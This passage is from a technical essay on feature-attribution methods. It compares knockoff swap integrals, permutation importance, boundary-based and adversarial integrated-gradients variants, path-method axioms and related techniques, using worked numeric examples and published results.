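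Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, give an example of the second condition with three features. Swapping the first and third features with their X̃ counterparts turns (X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃) into (X̃₁, X₂, X̃₃, X₁, X̃₂, X₃), and no statistical test could tell the two lists apart with any amount of data.

Take waist x₁ and BMI x₂, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a Gaussian distribution and a correlation of 0.9. The second condition requires x̃₁ to have a correlation of 0.9 with x₂, and also with x̃₂. Conditional permutation achieves the first of these but not the second. If we apply it to each column separately, the two new columns have a correlation of only about 0.73 with each other. The following recipe meets both requirements:

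x̃₁ = (18x₂ − x₁)/19 + e

x̃₂ = (18x₁ − x₂)/19 + e

Here e is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 0.19, and each person's two knockoffs share the same draw of e. Each knockoff then has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with its own original.

The correlation of 0.8 is a compromise. A copy of the original column, with a correlation of 1, also satisfies both conditions, as Gimenez and colleagues note, but it is useless because moving toward it changes nothing. A lower correlation makes the displacement longer, so a swap can reveal more. In this example, 0.8 is the lowest correlation possible for a valid pair of knockoffs that treats the two features alike.

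Outside such simple cases, making knockoffs is hard because it requires a model of how all the features vary together. Watson and Wright cite a proof that no efficient method works for every distribution. For continuous features, *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) requires only conditional expectations, meaning the average value of one variable given others, instead of the full distribution. It works with any model that has already been trained.

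### How far each path strays from the data

With the Gaussian example we can compare the two directions at every path position, moving waist and leaving BMI where it is. Along the knockoff path, the covariance of waist and BMI is

(1 − λ) × 0.9 + λ × 0.9 = 0.9

at every λ. A shuffled column has no covariance with BMI, so the second term disappears and leaves 0.9(1 − λ). This is zero at λ = 1 and negative beyond it, which means that people with a high BMI now tend to get small waists.

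Covariance alone does not measure how unusual the inputs are, because the moved column also spreads out. A more direct measure is the typical gap between a person's waist and the waist their BMI predicts. In real data, this gap is 0.44. The last two columns of the table give the gap as a multiple of its normal size.

| λ | Covariance with BMI, knockoff | Covariance with BMI, shuffled | Gap, knockoff | Gap, shuffled |
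|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.9 | −8.1 | 14 | 32 |

The knockoff path moves toward the middle of the band, returns to a normal gap at λ = 1, and then leaves the band. It doesn't go as far out as a plain shuffle until about λ = 2.6. A constant replacement, which sets everyone's waist to the average, falls between the two, with a gap of 2.1 at λ = 1.

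By λ = 10, neither path resembles the data. The moved waist values have a standard deviation of about 6.1 on the knockoff path and 13.5 on the shuffled one, compared with 1 in real data. The knockoff path still keeps the covariance at 0.9, but this matters little because the correlation has fallen to 0.15. So the knockoff's advantage is limited to the first two or three units of the path.

The two paths also differ in length. A typical displacement is 0.63 toward the knockoff and 1.41 toward a shuffled value, so one unit of λ moves the feature 2.2 times as far under shuffling. Comparing a swap integral with a permutation integral at the same Λ therefore involves different distances as well as different directions.

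### Is the input at λ = 1 really on the manifold?

For the original columns, Gimenez and colleagues are right that the path is on the data manifold at λ = 1, because the second condition gives (x̃₁, x₂) the same distribution as (x₁, x₂).

But their classifier also sees the knockoff columns, and only the x₁ column moves. When x₁ reaches x̃₁, the classifier receives x̃₁ twice, as (x̃₁, x₂, x̃₁, x̃₂), although those two columns had a correlation of 0.8 in training. The second condition covers a full exchange, in which x₁ also takes the knockoff's place, but it doesn't cover a change to x₁ alone.

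How much this matters depends on the data. In the illustration with a single feature and its knockoff, duplicating a value puts the point on the diagonal, in the middle of the region where the network trained. In the Gaussian example, it produces an input unlike any training case. Both knockoffs contain the same e, so every training case satisfies x₁ + x̃₁ = x₂ + x̃₂ exactly, but after the move the two sides typically differ by 0.63. If the knockoffs were closer to their originals, training cases would satisfy the equation only roughly, and the duplicate would stand out less.

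If the classifier ignores the knockoff columns, the duplicate has no effect and the claim holds. The classifier has some reason to ignore them, since they add no information about the label. But it might rely on both the original and the knockoff when the two are very similar, and then its input at λ = 1 is a combination that never occurred in training. The false discovery guarantee holds in both cases, because moving the knockoff column onto the original also creates a duplicate, so an irrelevant feature and its knockoff are affected equally. The duplicate may still reduce power by adding noise to the comparison.

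Exchanging both columns at once would avoid the duplicate, but the accuracy lost would then be the same for the feature and its knockoff, so their difference would always be zero. Watson and Wright avoid the problem by training the model on the original columns only. They replace a feature with its knockoff, measure how much the model's loss changes on each case, and test whether the average increase is above zero. If the knockoffs are valid, the input at λ = 1 is realistic in every column the model uses.

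### How much the replacement changes the scores

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) compare plain shuffling with conditional permutation and knockoffs. They convert each feature to a Gaussian scale by rank, create the replacement on that scale and convert it back, which keeps every replacement within the range of observed values. They prove that the new points have the same distribution as the real ones if the features are jointly Gaussian on the converted scale.

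One of their tests repeats Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation, again with 2,000 cases and 50 repetitions. They knew the true function, so they could calculate the correct conditional importance of x₁, which is 0.167 when it is independent of x₂ and 0.033 when the correlation is 0.9. At 0.9, both restricted methods gave estimates close to 0.033 for the linear model and the neural network, but the estimates varied more for the random forest. Plain shuffling still gave values near 0.167 for the linear model and the network, and a higher value for the forest.

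Borgonovo and colleagues count all of these departures from 0.033 against shuffling, but they have two different causes. Hooker and Mentch show that for a linear model, shuffling gives

2 × weight² × variance of the feature

whatever the correlations. With a weight of 1 and a variance of 1/12, that is 0.167. Conditional replacement gives the same expression with only the part of the variance that the other features can't predict, which here is about a fifth of the total. The linear model extrapolates correctly into the empty corners, so its 0.167 contains no extrapolation error. It accurately measures how strongly the model responds to x₁, while 0.033 measures what x₁ adds to x₂. Only the forest's excess over 0.167 comes from bad predictions in the corners.

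Extrapolation errors can be far larger on real data. Borgonovo and colleagues trained three models on the Boston housing data, which contain 506 entries with 13 features and a house value in thousands of dollars. One model, a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, predicted the test data well. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised its squared error by about 220, while predicting the average value for every house would give a total error of only 84. Conditional permutation reduced this feature's score, the increase in error, to 0.72, and reduced the crime rate's score from 95 to 0.65. Knockoffs reduced the zoning score only to 54, so the two realistic replacements can disagree widely.

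For the neural network, access to highways scored about four times as high under plain shuffling as under conditional permutation. For the random forest, the choice made little difference, even though forests did badly in the simulation. A likely reason is that a forest averages labels from its training data, so its predictions stay within their range, while a product of two features can grow without limit when their values form an unrealistic pair. The swap integral offers some similar protection for any model because it counts correct predictions, so one absurd output can reduce the count by at most one.

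### When a realistic replacement hides a feature

With realistic replacements, a feature can get zero importance even when the model uses no other feature. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the model's output is f = x₁. The second condition then requires x̃₁ to equal x₂ as well, so the only valid knockoff of x₁ is x₁ itself. The displacement is therefore zero, and so is the swap integral for any upper limit. But if the two classes are equally common and the sign of f always predicts the class correctly, shuffling x₁ lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to about 50%.

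The copy x₂ also scores zero, so someone who selected features by these scores would discard both columns and lose all the information about the label. Chamma and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for conditional permutation, attribute it to the definition of conditional importance, and advise removing such duplicates beforehand. They leave another remedy, scoring groups of features together, to future work. Moving x₁ and x₂ jointly to a new value would reveal the information they share.

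The problem also affects features that are only nearly identical, and it worsens as their correlation rises. With a correlation of 0.99 between waist and BMI, the typical displacement toward the best pair of knockoffs shrinks from 0.63 to 0.20, and with 0.999 it is 0.06. Extending the path to λ = 10 makes up for some of this, but only by leaving the data manifold, and no upper limit on λ is large enough for an exact copy.

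A score of zero is correct if the question is whether x₁ carries information beyond x₂, but not if the question is whether the model uses x₁. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses x₁ needs a replacement that breaks the link between the columns. Unrealistic inputs can even be the relevant ones, because people sometimes change one feature and leave the others alone. For example, a loan applicant can pay off a debt without changing anything else that usually goes with being in debt. The auditor still has to find out whether a large score reflects how the model treats applicants like that or an erratic prediction about an applicant who could not exist.

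The same disagreement appears in the literature on Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the expected output when a case's features are revealed one at a time, in every possible order. Chen and colleagues compared two ways to replace the features not yet revealed. The off-manifold version draws replacement values without regard to the revealed features, and the on-manifold version draws values that fit them. For f = x₁ with an exact copy x₂, the off-manifold version gives all the credit to x₁, while the on-manifold version splits it equally between x₁ and x₂ because revealing either one reveals the output.

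Critics of the on-manifold version object that it gives x₂ credit although the model never uses it, as happened with BMI in the mortality model. Critics of the off-manifold version point to results like one that Borgonovo and colleagues found in the Boston regression, which predicts house values in thousands of dollars. For a house worth 8.8, which the model valued at 6.0, the property tax rate had a Shapley value of 448. One of the predictions used to calculate this figure was a house value of about −1,000.

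## Aiming at the nearest decision boundary

A replacement chosen in advance can lead away from the decision boundary, as the 84 cm knockoff did in the waist example. Several methods avoid this by using the classifier to choose a direction in which a short move changes the predicted class. These methods measure the move by distance, whereas the swap integral uses units of λ, and the two measures can rank features differently.

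### Distance and direction in a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier computes the score 3x₁ + x₂ and predicts the positive class when the score is above 2. The input (1, 1) has a score of 4, and its true class is positive. If x₁ moves by −1 per unit of λ, the score falls by 3 per unit and reaches the boundary at λ = 0.67. If x₂ moves at that rate instead, the score falls by 1 per unit and reaches the boundary at λ = 2. With Λ = 10, the areas are 9.33 for x₁ and 8 for x₂, so the areas rank the features in the same order as the coefficients do.

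If the replacement for x₁ is nearer, so that x₁ moves by only −0.2 per unit of λ, the crossing comes at λ = 3.33 and the area for x₁ drops to 6.67, below that of x₂. Only the length of the displacement has changed. The classifier, the input and the direction are the same, and the boundary is still 0.67 away along x₁.

The length of the path can also change which feature IG ranks higher. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a score that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With (0, 0) as the replacement, IG assigns 2.5 to x₁ and 3.5 to x₂ at the input (1.5, 1.5), but 10 to x₁ and 6 to x₂ at (4, 4). Both inputs lie where x₁ has three times the effect of x₂, but two thirds of the shorter path runs through the region where x₂ has the larger effect.

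One way to fix the swap integral is to measure the path by distance travelled. In the linear example, x₁ then crosses at 0.67 and x₂ at 2 wherever their replacements lie, and with distance capped at 10 units, the areas are 9.33 and 8 both times. Features in different units would need a common scale, such as each column's standard deviation. Comparing a feature with its knockoff would still be fair, because each moves toward the other and so covers the same distance.

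However, rescaling every case to travel at the same speed discards the distance to the replacement. When a feature moves alone, the replacement then determines only whether it moves up or down. A knockoff is often close because the other features leave the value little room to change, so ignoring the distance pushes tightly correlated features off the data manifold sooner.

### Comparing knockoffs and shuffles at equal distance

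Gimenez and colleagues use Gaussian knockoffs, whose covariance with the original feature is the feature's variance minus a positive number D. The displacement toward a knockoff therefore has variance 2D, while the displacement toward a shuffled value has twice the feature's variance. The knockoff displacement is shorter whenever D is below the feature's variance, as in the waist and BMI example. Shorter steps delay decision-boundary crossings, but they also keep the inputs realistic up to a larger λ. Gimenez and colleagues found that the swap integral has more power, but because they ran both integrals to λ = 10, their result does not separate the benefit of a better direction from that of shorter steps.

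In that example, we can separate the two by comparing the paths at the same typical distance. The gap again measures how far waist measurements are from the values predicted from BMI, with 1.0 as normal.

| Typical distance moved | Gap, knockoff | Gap, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.26 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 6.3 | 13.8 | 14.2 |

The gaps were 1.0 and 3.1 at λ = 1 but are 1.0 and 1.5 at equal distance, so most of the knockoff's advantage at λ = 1 comes from its shorter step. By the far end of the path, the direction makes almost no difference. In this example, stopping the permutation integral at λ = 4.5 would cover the same typical distance as stopping the swap integral at 10, making the comparison fairer.

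### How the methods search

For a linear classifier, the direction perpendicular to the boundary describes the decision completely. In the example above, this direction is (3, 1), and the slope at any input gives it. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of many flat pieces, and the slope at the input may not be perpendicular to any of them. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) therefore use the closest input that the network puts in another class as the replacement in IG. They call this method boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG). Finding the exact closest point takes too much computation for large networks, so they run three standard adversarial attacks (programs that search for small changes that alter a prediction) and keep the closest result.

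In the linear example, the nearest boundary point is (0.4, 0.8). With that point as the baseline, IG gives x₁ a score of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and x₂ a score of 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The coefficients differ by a factor of 3, but the scores differ by a factor of 9 because x₁ moves three times as far as x₂ and also changes the output three times as much per unit moved.

*Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) presents a method, AGI, that searches separately for a boundary with each of several other classes. For photographs with 1,000 possible classes, Pan, Li and Zhu pick 20 at random. For each chosen class, AGI repeatedly moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount to raise that class's output. For each pixel, it adds up the original class's slope times the pixel's movement, stopping when the prediction changes to the chosen class or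 the search reaches a step limit. It then sums the results over the chosen classes. In the linear example, equal steps lead to (0.5, 0.5) and scores of 1.5 and 0.5, which restores the ratio of 3 to 1.

AGI relies on class probabilities summing to one, so explaining why a photograph is classified as a koala amounts to explaining why it isn't classified as anything else. When Pan and colleagues compared the koala class with toilet tissue, only the animal received high scores, but part of the tree trunk also did in the comparison with polecat.

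Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, guide the search with a real example of another class:

1. Choose a reference image from another class and record the network's internal activations for it, usually in the second-to-last layer.
2. Calculate which small change to the input would bring its activations closer to the reference's the fastest.
3. Move the input a fixed distance that way and save the result.
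4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 500 times for ordinary photographs. The last image is the replacement.
5. Go back through the saved images, adding up the slope of the original class's output times each pixel's movement.
6. Average the scores over about ten references.

The method is named for the two gradients it multiplies, one that sets the direction and one that measures the effect on the output. It takes 10 to 20 times as long to run as IG.

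SIGMA (2026) needs neither a reference nor access to the network's internal layers. Henry, Ruget and colleagues, in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, construct each path by trial and error:

1. Draw +1 or −1 at random for every pixel and scale the pattern down.
2. Add the pattern to the image, then subtract it from the image instead, and compare the network's confidence in the original class.
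3. Move the image along the pattern in whichever direction lowers the confidence, and farther if the difference was larger.
4. Compute the slopes at the new image and divide the drop in confidence among the pixels in proportion to their slopes.
5. Repeat until the confidence falls below 1%, and add up the scores.
6. Average over seven such paths.

Step 4 makes the scores sum to the total drop in confidence. This step matches the proportional rule that Myana and colleagues use to describe IG. But in SIGMA some pixels move up while others move down by the same amount, and a pixel's share doesn't reflect which way it moved. The rule can also be unstable. If two pixels have slopes of 1 and −1.1, the slopes sum to −0.1, and a drop of 0.1 gives them scores of −1 and 1.1. Each score has the opposite sign to its slope and is at least ten times as large as the drop.

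### The case for letting the classifier choose

With a black baseline, IG explains how the prediction for a photograph differs from the prediction for a black image, which is rarely what the user wants to know. Using a point on the boundary as the baseline instead explains what puts the input on its side of the boundary. Wang and colleagues show that switching between a black and a white baseline can change which of two dogs in a photograph IG identifies as the reason the network predicted "Labrador retriever". BIG attributed the prediction to the black dog, and a further experiment that altered the image supported that answer.

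Pan and colleagues also argue that adversarial examples are clearly defined, while the choice of baseline is subjective. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) repeats the argument that, given a network, one can define the baseline as an adversarial example instead of choosing a baseline for each task.

But the definition depends on how one measures distance. Suppose we record x₁ in the linear example in units ten times smaller. Its coefficient becomes 0.3 and its value 10, and the classifier makes the same predictions. But the nearest boundary point changes, and the scores go from 1.8 and 0.2 to 0.17 and 1.83. IG with a fixed baseline doesn't have this problem. The problem hardly matters for photographs, since all pixels share a scale, but anyone who applies BIG to waist and BMI has to decide how many centimetres are equivalent to one unit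 of BMI.

The search also involves choices that affect the scores, such as the class of the reference in IG². Zhuo and Ge compared references from classes that the network rated as likely for the photograph with references from random other classes. They measured how well the scores separated pixels inside regions that people had marked from pixels outside, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Likely classes did better in photographs with distracting objects (0.905 against 0.864) but worse on plain backgrounds (0.755 against 0.781).

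### How the methods do in tests

By the same measure, on photographs classified by the Inception-v3 network, IG² scored 0.805, compared with 0.536 for IG from black and 0.666 for expected gradients. Zhuo and Ge also tested the endpoint and the route separately, on maps of defects in silicon wafers. Replacing black with the IG² endpoint, while keeping the straight line, raised the score from 0.732 to 0.845. Adding the curved route raised it only to 0.849. In a second test, which reveals the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks how quickly the network's confidence recovers, the endpoint raised the score from 0.829 to 0.842, and adding the route raised it to 0.898. Most of the improvement in locating the defect therefore came from the endpoint, while the route contributed more to ranking the pixels by their effect on the network.

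Henry and colleagues ran a similar revealing test on 1,000 photographs with four networks. They also used medical and security images to check how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the region experts had marked.

| Test | IG | IG² | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing, ResNet50 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Revealing, InceptionV3 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Revealing, MobileNetV2 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
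| Revealing, vision transformer | 0.76 | – | 0.75 |
| Top pixel in region, lung scans | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Top pixel in region, baggage X-rays | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

SIGMA's advantage on photographs is small, and on lung scans plain IG locates the nodule far more often. IG² does much worse here than in Zhuo and Ge's own tests, where it scored 0.656 on the revealing test with Inception-v3, compared with 0.476 for IG. Like Zhuo and Ge, Henry and colleagues used random references and the second-to-last layer, so the original advantage must depend on less obvious details of the setup.

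The results for BIG suggest that the nearest boundary alone is not enough. On 1,500 photographs with a standard network, 54% of BIG's attribution fell inside the box around the labelled object, compared with 50% for IG. Using only the slope at the boundary point gave 47%. Smoothed gradients, which average the slopes at randomly perturbed copies of the image and don't search for a boundary, reached 55%. BIG had a clear lead on another measure, the share of pixels inside the box with positive scores, at 87% compared with 51% for IG.

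AGI may benefit more from staying close to the input than from crossing a boundary. When Pan and colleagues inserted the top pixels first on Inception-v3, AGI scored 0.561 and IG scored 0.294, but the plain gradient reached 0.537. When they deleted the top pixels first, where lower is better, IG did best, with 0.032 against 0.048 for AGI. Yang and colleagues compared AGI with IG paths that start from real training images whose outputs resembled the input's. These paths require no search for a boundary, yet on 50,000 photographs they did slightly better than AGI for both networks, in insertion (0.547 against 0.531 for ResNet-34) and in deletion (0.257 against 0.278).

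### When the nearest boundary is not among real data

The shortest path to a boundary often runs in a direction in which real data never vary. Suppose x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, and the classifier computes 20(x₁ − x₂) + 2x₃, with the boundary at zero. The first term is zero for all real data, so only x₃ can change the prediction. From the input (1, 1, 1), the boundary is a distance of 1 away if only x₃ moves, but about 0.07 away if x₁ and x₂ move apart. BIG therefore gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 0.995 each, and x₃ a score of 0.01.

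These scores are useful for learning how an attacker could fool the classifier, but they are almost exactly wrong about which features carry information about the label. The swap integral handles this case correctly because the only valid knockoff of x₁ is x₁ itself. Giving early crossings more weight, as the factor Λ − λ does, therefore makes sense only while the path is still among real data.

Real networks show the same problem. Henry and colleagues started seven SIGMA paths from a photograph of a goldfish. The network classified the final images as loggerhead turtles, tiger sharks or hammerheads, but they still looked like noisy goldfish to a person. They also lay outside the clusters of their new classes in a map of the network's internal activations.

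Zhuo and Ge agree that a minimal adversarial example is usually unrealistic, but argue that their endpoint stays close to real images of the other class. However, their search only matches activations, which very different images can share, and doesn't check whether the resulting image is realistic. The search takes the same kind of gradient steps as an adversarial attack, without the usual limit on their total size. If the endpoint is unrealistic, curving the path to stay near real data cannot help.

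Training the classifier to keep its predictions under attack can help. If tiny changes no longer alter the prediction, the nearest boundary crossing is more likely to involve something a person would recognise. Wang and colleagues found that the average difference between the IG and BIG scores was 17.07 for a standard network and 0.69 for one trained this way, though part of the drop may reflect smaller slopes. This doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier that lacks such training.

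The alternative is to require a realistic replacement from the start. For medical images, Geiger and colleagues require a baseline that gives a near-neutral classifier output for the disease, lies on the data manifold, and is close to the patient's own image. They generate a healthy version of each image and use it as the IG baseline. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, disease can appear as missing pressure, so a baseline of zeros gives no score to the areas that show the disease. A healthy version has normal pressure in those areas, so IG can score them.

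One of their two generators, a diffusion model, adds noise to the image and then removes it while steering toward healthy examples, without using the classifier. This avoids adversarial shortcuts, but it also means that IG gives a score of zero to any pixel the generator leaves unchanged. Geiger and colleagues prove that the largest possible error in the scores grows in proportion to the distance between the generated image and a perfect healthy counterpart. If the generator fails to repair a diseased area, IG will miss that area even if the classifier relied on it.

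## Choosing the route when several features move together

Moving several features at once requires choosing a route between the input and the replacement, and this choice can affect each feature's share of the total. IG uses a straight line, on which every feature moves at a constant speed and all of them finish at the same time.

### How the route changes the scores

Suppose the output is x₁x₂, the replacement is (0, 0), the input is (1, 1), and the route follows the curve x₂ = x₁ᵃ. Setting a = 1 gives the straight line. With a larger a, x₁ moves ahead and x₂ catches up near the end. On each short step, x₁ earns its slope, which is x₂, times its movement, so the scores are

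score of x₁ = ∫₀¹ x₁ᵃ dx₁ = 1/(a + 1)

score of x₂ = 1 − 1/(a + 1) = a/(a + 1)

IG gives each feature 1/2, while a = 3 gives 1/4 and 3/4. With x₁ plotted horizontally and x₂ vertically, the score of x₁ is the area under the route, so switching routes changes the score by the area between the two routes. For other smooth functions of two features, each part of that area is weighted by the interaction there, which is how fast the slope for x₁ changes as x₂ rises.

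In a classifier, features interact mostly near the decision boundary, so the scores depend mainly on where the route crosses it. Suppose a classifier flags a patient only if two test results are both above 0.5. The output jumps from 0 to 1 when the last of the two results passes 0.5, and that feature gets credit for the whole jump.

Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example, in which the output is min(x₁, x₂), the replacement is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). On the straight line x₁ is always the smaller value, so IG gives it the whole change of 1. If the features move one at a time, the first move has no effect because the other feature is still zero, so the feature that moves last gets the whole change. The Shapley value averages over the two orders and gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

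The two answers are related. If each feature moves in two equal steps instead of one, and we average over all six orders of the four steps, x₁ gets 2/3. With three steps each, it gets 3/4. As the steps get smaller, most orders stay close to the straight line, so the average approaches IG's answer.

IG takes much less computation than the exact Shapley value, which requires going through every possible order of the features. IG also avoids the mixed inputs that come from moving one feature at a time, such as a person with a new waist measurement but the old BMI.

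But using a single route can make the scores unstable. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that IG's scores can change abruptly with the input if the network contains ReLUs or maximums. For the same output, min(x₁, x₂), IG gives all the credit to x₁ at the input (1, 1.01) and all of it to x₂ at (1.01, 1). At (1, 1), the straight line runs along the function's kink, where the slopes don't exist. The Shapley value is close to one half for each feature at all three inputs.

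### Which properties single out the straight line

A general path method follows a route γ(α) from the replacement to the input and gives feature i the score

∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(α) dα

where γᵢ′(α) is the speed at which feature i moves. Sundararajan and colleagues justify IG by axioms, properties that any good attribution method should have. Besides completeness, three of them matter here:

- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
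- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output scores zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores.

The 2017 paper "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claimed that path methods are the only methods with all four properties, citing a theorem on cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. It also claimed that integrated gradients (IG) is the only path method that preserves symmetry, meaning that it gives equal scores to two features that play the same role in the function and have equal values at both ends of the path.

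Lundstrom and colleagues show that the first claim is false as stated. In Friedman's setting, costs never fall when a participant demands more, and nobody pays a negative share. These conditions allow only averages of routes on which no feature reverses direction. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so an attribution method must be able to give negative scores, and this also allows routes on which features do reverse direction.

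For the output x₁x₂, a route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) can go right, up, left and down around the unit square, then right and up again. The score for x₁ is −1, from the move left, and the score for x₂ is 2, from the two moves up. A method that always used such a route would have all four properties, but no average of one-way routes could give a negative score here, because the output never falls when either feature rises. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether every method with the four properties uses routes of some kind.

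Their fix adds an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their replacements toward their input values. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of one-way path methods. The Shapley value is one of these averages, so this result doesn't single out IG.

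Allowing features to turn back can also give credit to a feature that ends where it began. Suppose the output is x₁x₂ again and only x₁ differs between the replacement (0, 1) and the input (1, 1). A route that lowers x₂ to 0, raises x₁ to 1 and then restores x₂ gives x₂ all the credit. This can be useful because, as Kavak and Wachinger point out, one-way routes always give zero credit to a feature with the same value at both ends, such as a black pixel with a black replacement.

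Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas showed in 2021 that the symmetry axiom alone does not force a method to always use the straight line. A method can use the straight line when features share the same start and end values, as the axiom requires, and a different route otherwise. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* rules out such methods by also requiring that scores stay the same when a feature's units change, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Every route must then be a stretched copy of the one from (0, 0, …) to (1, 1, …). On that route all features share the same endpoints, so symmetry forces them to move together in a straight line, and the stretched copies are therefore straight too.

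This result still assumes a single one-way route, which excludes the Shapley value by definition. Another characterisation in the same work drops that assumption. It keeps linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and independence of units, and adds proportionality, which requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the replacement is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features.

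Suppose two people invest x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and the return is (x₁ + x₂)³ = 64. IG gives them 16 and 48, in proportion to their investments, while the Shapley value gives them 19 and 45. A proportional split makes sense for money, but it is less obviously right for two pixels or two blood tests.

One of the remaining characterisations requires that a feature with a steeper slope than another everywhere between the endpoints never scores less per unit of movement. The other specifies the scores for products of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with replacement values of zero, IG splits the output 100 to 1 between x₁ and x₂, while the Shapley value splits it equally.

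A user who accepts one of these sets of axioms has a reason to use the straight line. But none of the axioms requires inputs along the route to resemble real data, so a route through more realistic inputs might still explain the classifier better.

### Attribution inside a network

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post from an AI safety organisation, gives a separate argument for using the straight line to score how much one layer of a network affects the next. It argues that the vector of a hidden layer's activations usually has no natural axes. If we rotate the axes so that one lies along the activation vector, the component on that axis should get all the credit, because the others are zero.

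Only the straight line guarantees that a component with the same value at both ends gets a score of zero, however we rotate the axes. Suppose the activations go from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and we rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that u runs along the diagonal and v runs across it. Then v is zero at both ends. If the next layer computes u times v, the route x₂ = x₁³ gives v a score of 1/4 and u a score of −1/4, while the straight line gives both zero.

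The post relies on Friedman's theorem without the later correction, so its claim that IG is the only suitable method holds only with the added assumption of non-decreasing positivity or something similar. The argument is also weaker when the individual features are meaningful, as with waist and BMI, because there is little reason to replace them with two arbitrary mixtures.

Apollo Research also has no principled way to choose the replacement inside a network. Two candidates are zero and a layer's average activation. But running one layer's average activation through the network generally doesn't produce the next layer's average, so scores based on averages don't add up consistently from layer to layer. A commenter on the post rejects completeness as a goal and sees no reason to care about slopes at the replacement.

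IG can also be used to measure how much of the input's credit passes through each neuron in a hidden layer. Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced this measure, called conductance. As the input moves along a straight line, the hidden activations usually follow a curve and may turn back, so conductance is a path method used in practice that non-decreasing positivity would exclude.

Lundstrom and colleagues tested conductance by switching off neurons in an image classifier. In a convolutional layer, switching off the highest-scoring neurons first quickly destroyed the classifier's accuracy. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference.

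They also modified the measure to find neurons that direct credit to one part of an image. In a photograph of two traffic lights, IG mostly highlighted the right one. When they switched off the 1% of neurons most responsible for this, the credit moved to the left light and the network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996. When they instead chose the 1% by ordinary conductance, the credit scattered and confidence fell to 0.939.

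In 2024, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which scores the connections between a language model's components. It compares a prompt with a corrupted version, such as one with a different name. Each connection's score is the change in its signal between the two prompts, multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to the receiving component's input. EAP-IG averages this slope over several mixtures of the two prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their words. The product only approximates a path integral, because the signals inside the model don't generally change at a constant rate as the mixture changes.

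The choice of replacement matters here too. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares a slope-based score for words in a prompt with a version that integrates along the line from all-zero embeddings. Integrating took more computation and made the attributions worse, according to the paper because part of the line passes through embeddings unlike anything the model trained on. EAP-IG at least has a real prompt at each end, although the mixtures in between are not real prompts.

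### Moving the features with the flattest slopes first

Guided IG, which Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes the order in which features move. At each step it computes the slopes and moves only the features whose slopes are smallest in absolute value. The aim is to keep the route out of regions with large, erratic slopes, which make heat maps noisy. Each feature still moves only toward its input value, so a black pixel with a black replacement scores zero.

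The rule can exaggerate small differences between features. For the output x₁x₂, the slope for x₁ is x₂ and the slope for x₂ is x₁. If x₁ is slightly larger, its slope is smaller, so a strict version of the rule moves x₁ again and widens the gap. x₁ reaches its final value while x₂ is still near zero, so x₁ gets almost no credit. Then x₂ moves and gets almost all of it. If x₂ had been slightly larger, the scores would be reversed, even though the two features are interchangeable.

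### Geodesic IG

Salek and Enguehard also use the classifier's slopes to choose the route, but they optimise the whole route at once. They define its length as

length = ∫₀¹ |∇F(γ(t)) · γ′(t)| dt

where the product inside is the rate at which the output changes along the route. The length is therefore the total amount by which the output rises and falls on the way. They call the shortest route a geodesic and integrate the slopes along it.

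This definition does not determine the scores. No route can be shorter than the difference between the outputs at its ends, and every route on which the output rises throughout has exactly that length. For x₁x₂, all the routes x₂ = x₁ᵃ are therefore geodesics of length 1, although their scores range from nearly (1, 0) to nearly (0, 1). Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that geodesics are not unique in flat regions, but the same is true even where the slopes are steep, because moving along a line of equal output adds no length.

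Their algorithms use a different cost, which counts the size of the slopes whichever way the route is heading. For problems with few features, the method works as follows:

1. Take a sample of points that includes the replacement and the input, and link each point to its nearest neighbours.
2. Give each link a cost equal to its ordinary length times the average size of the slopes along it.
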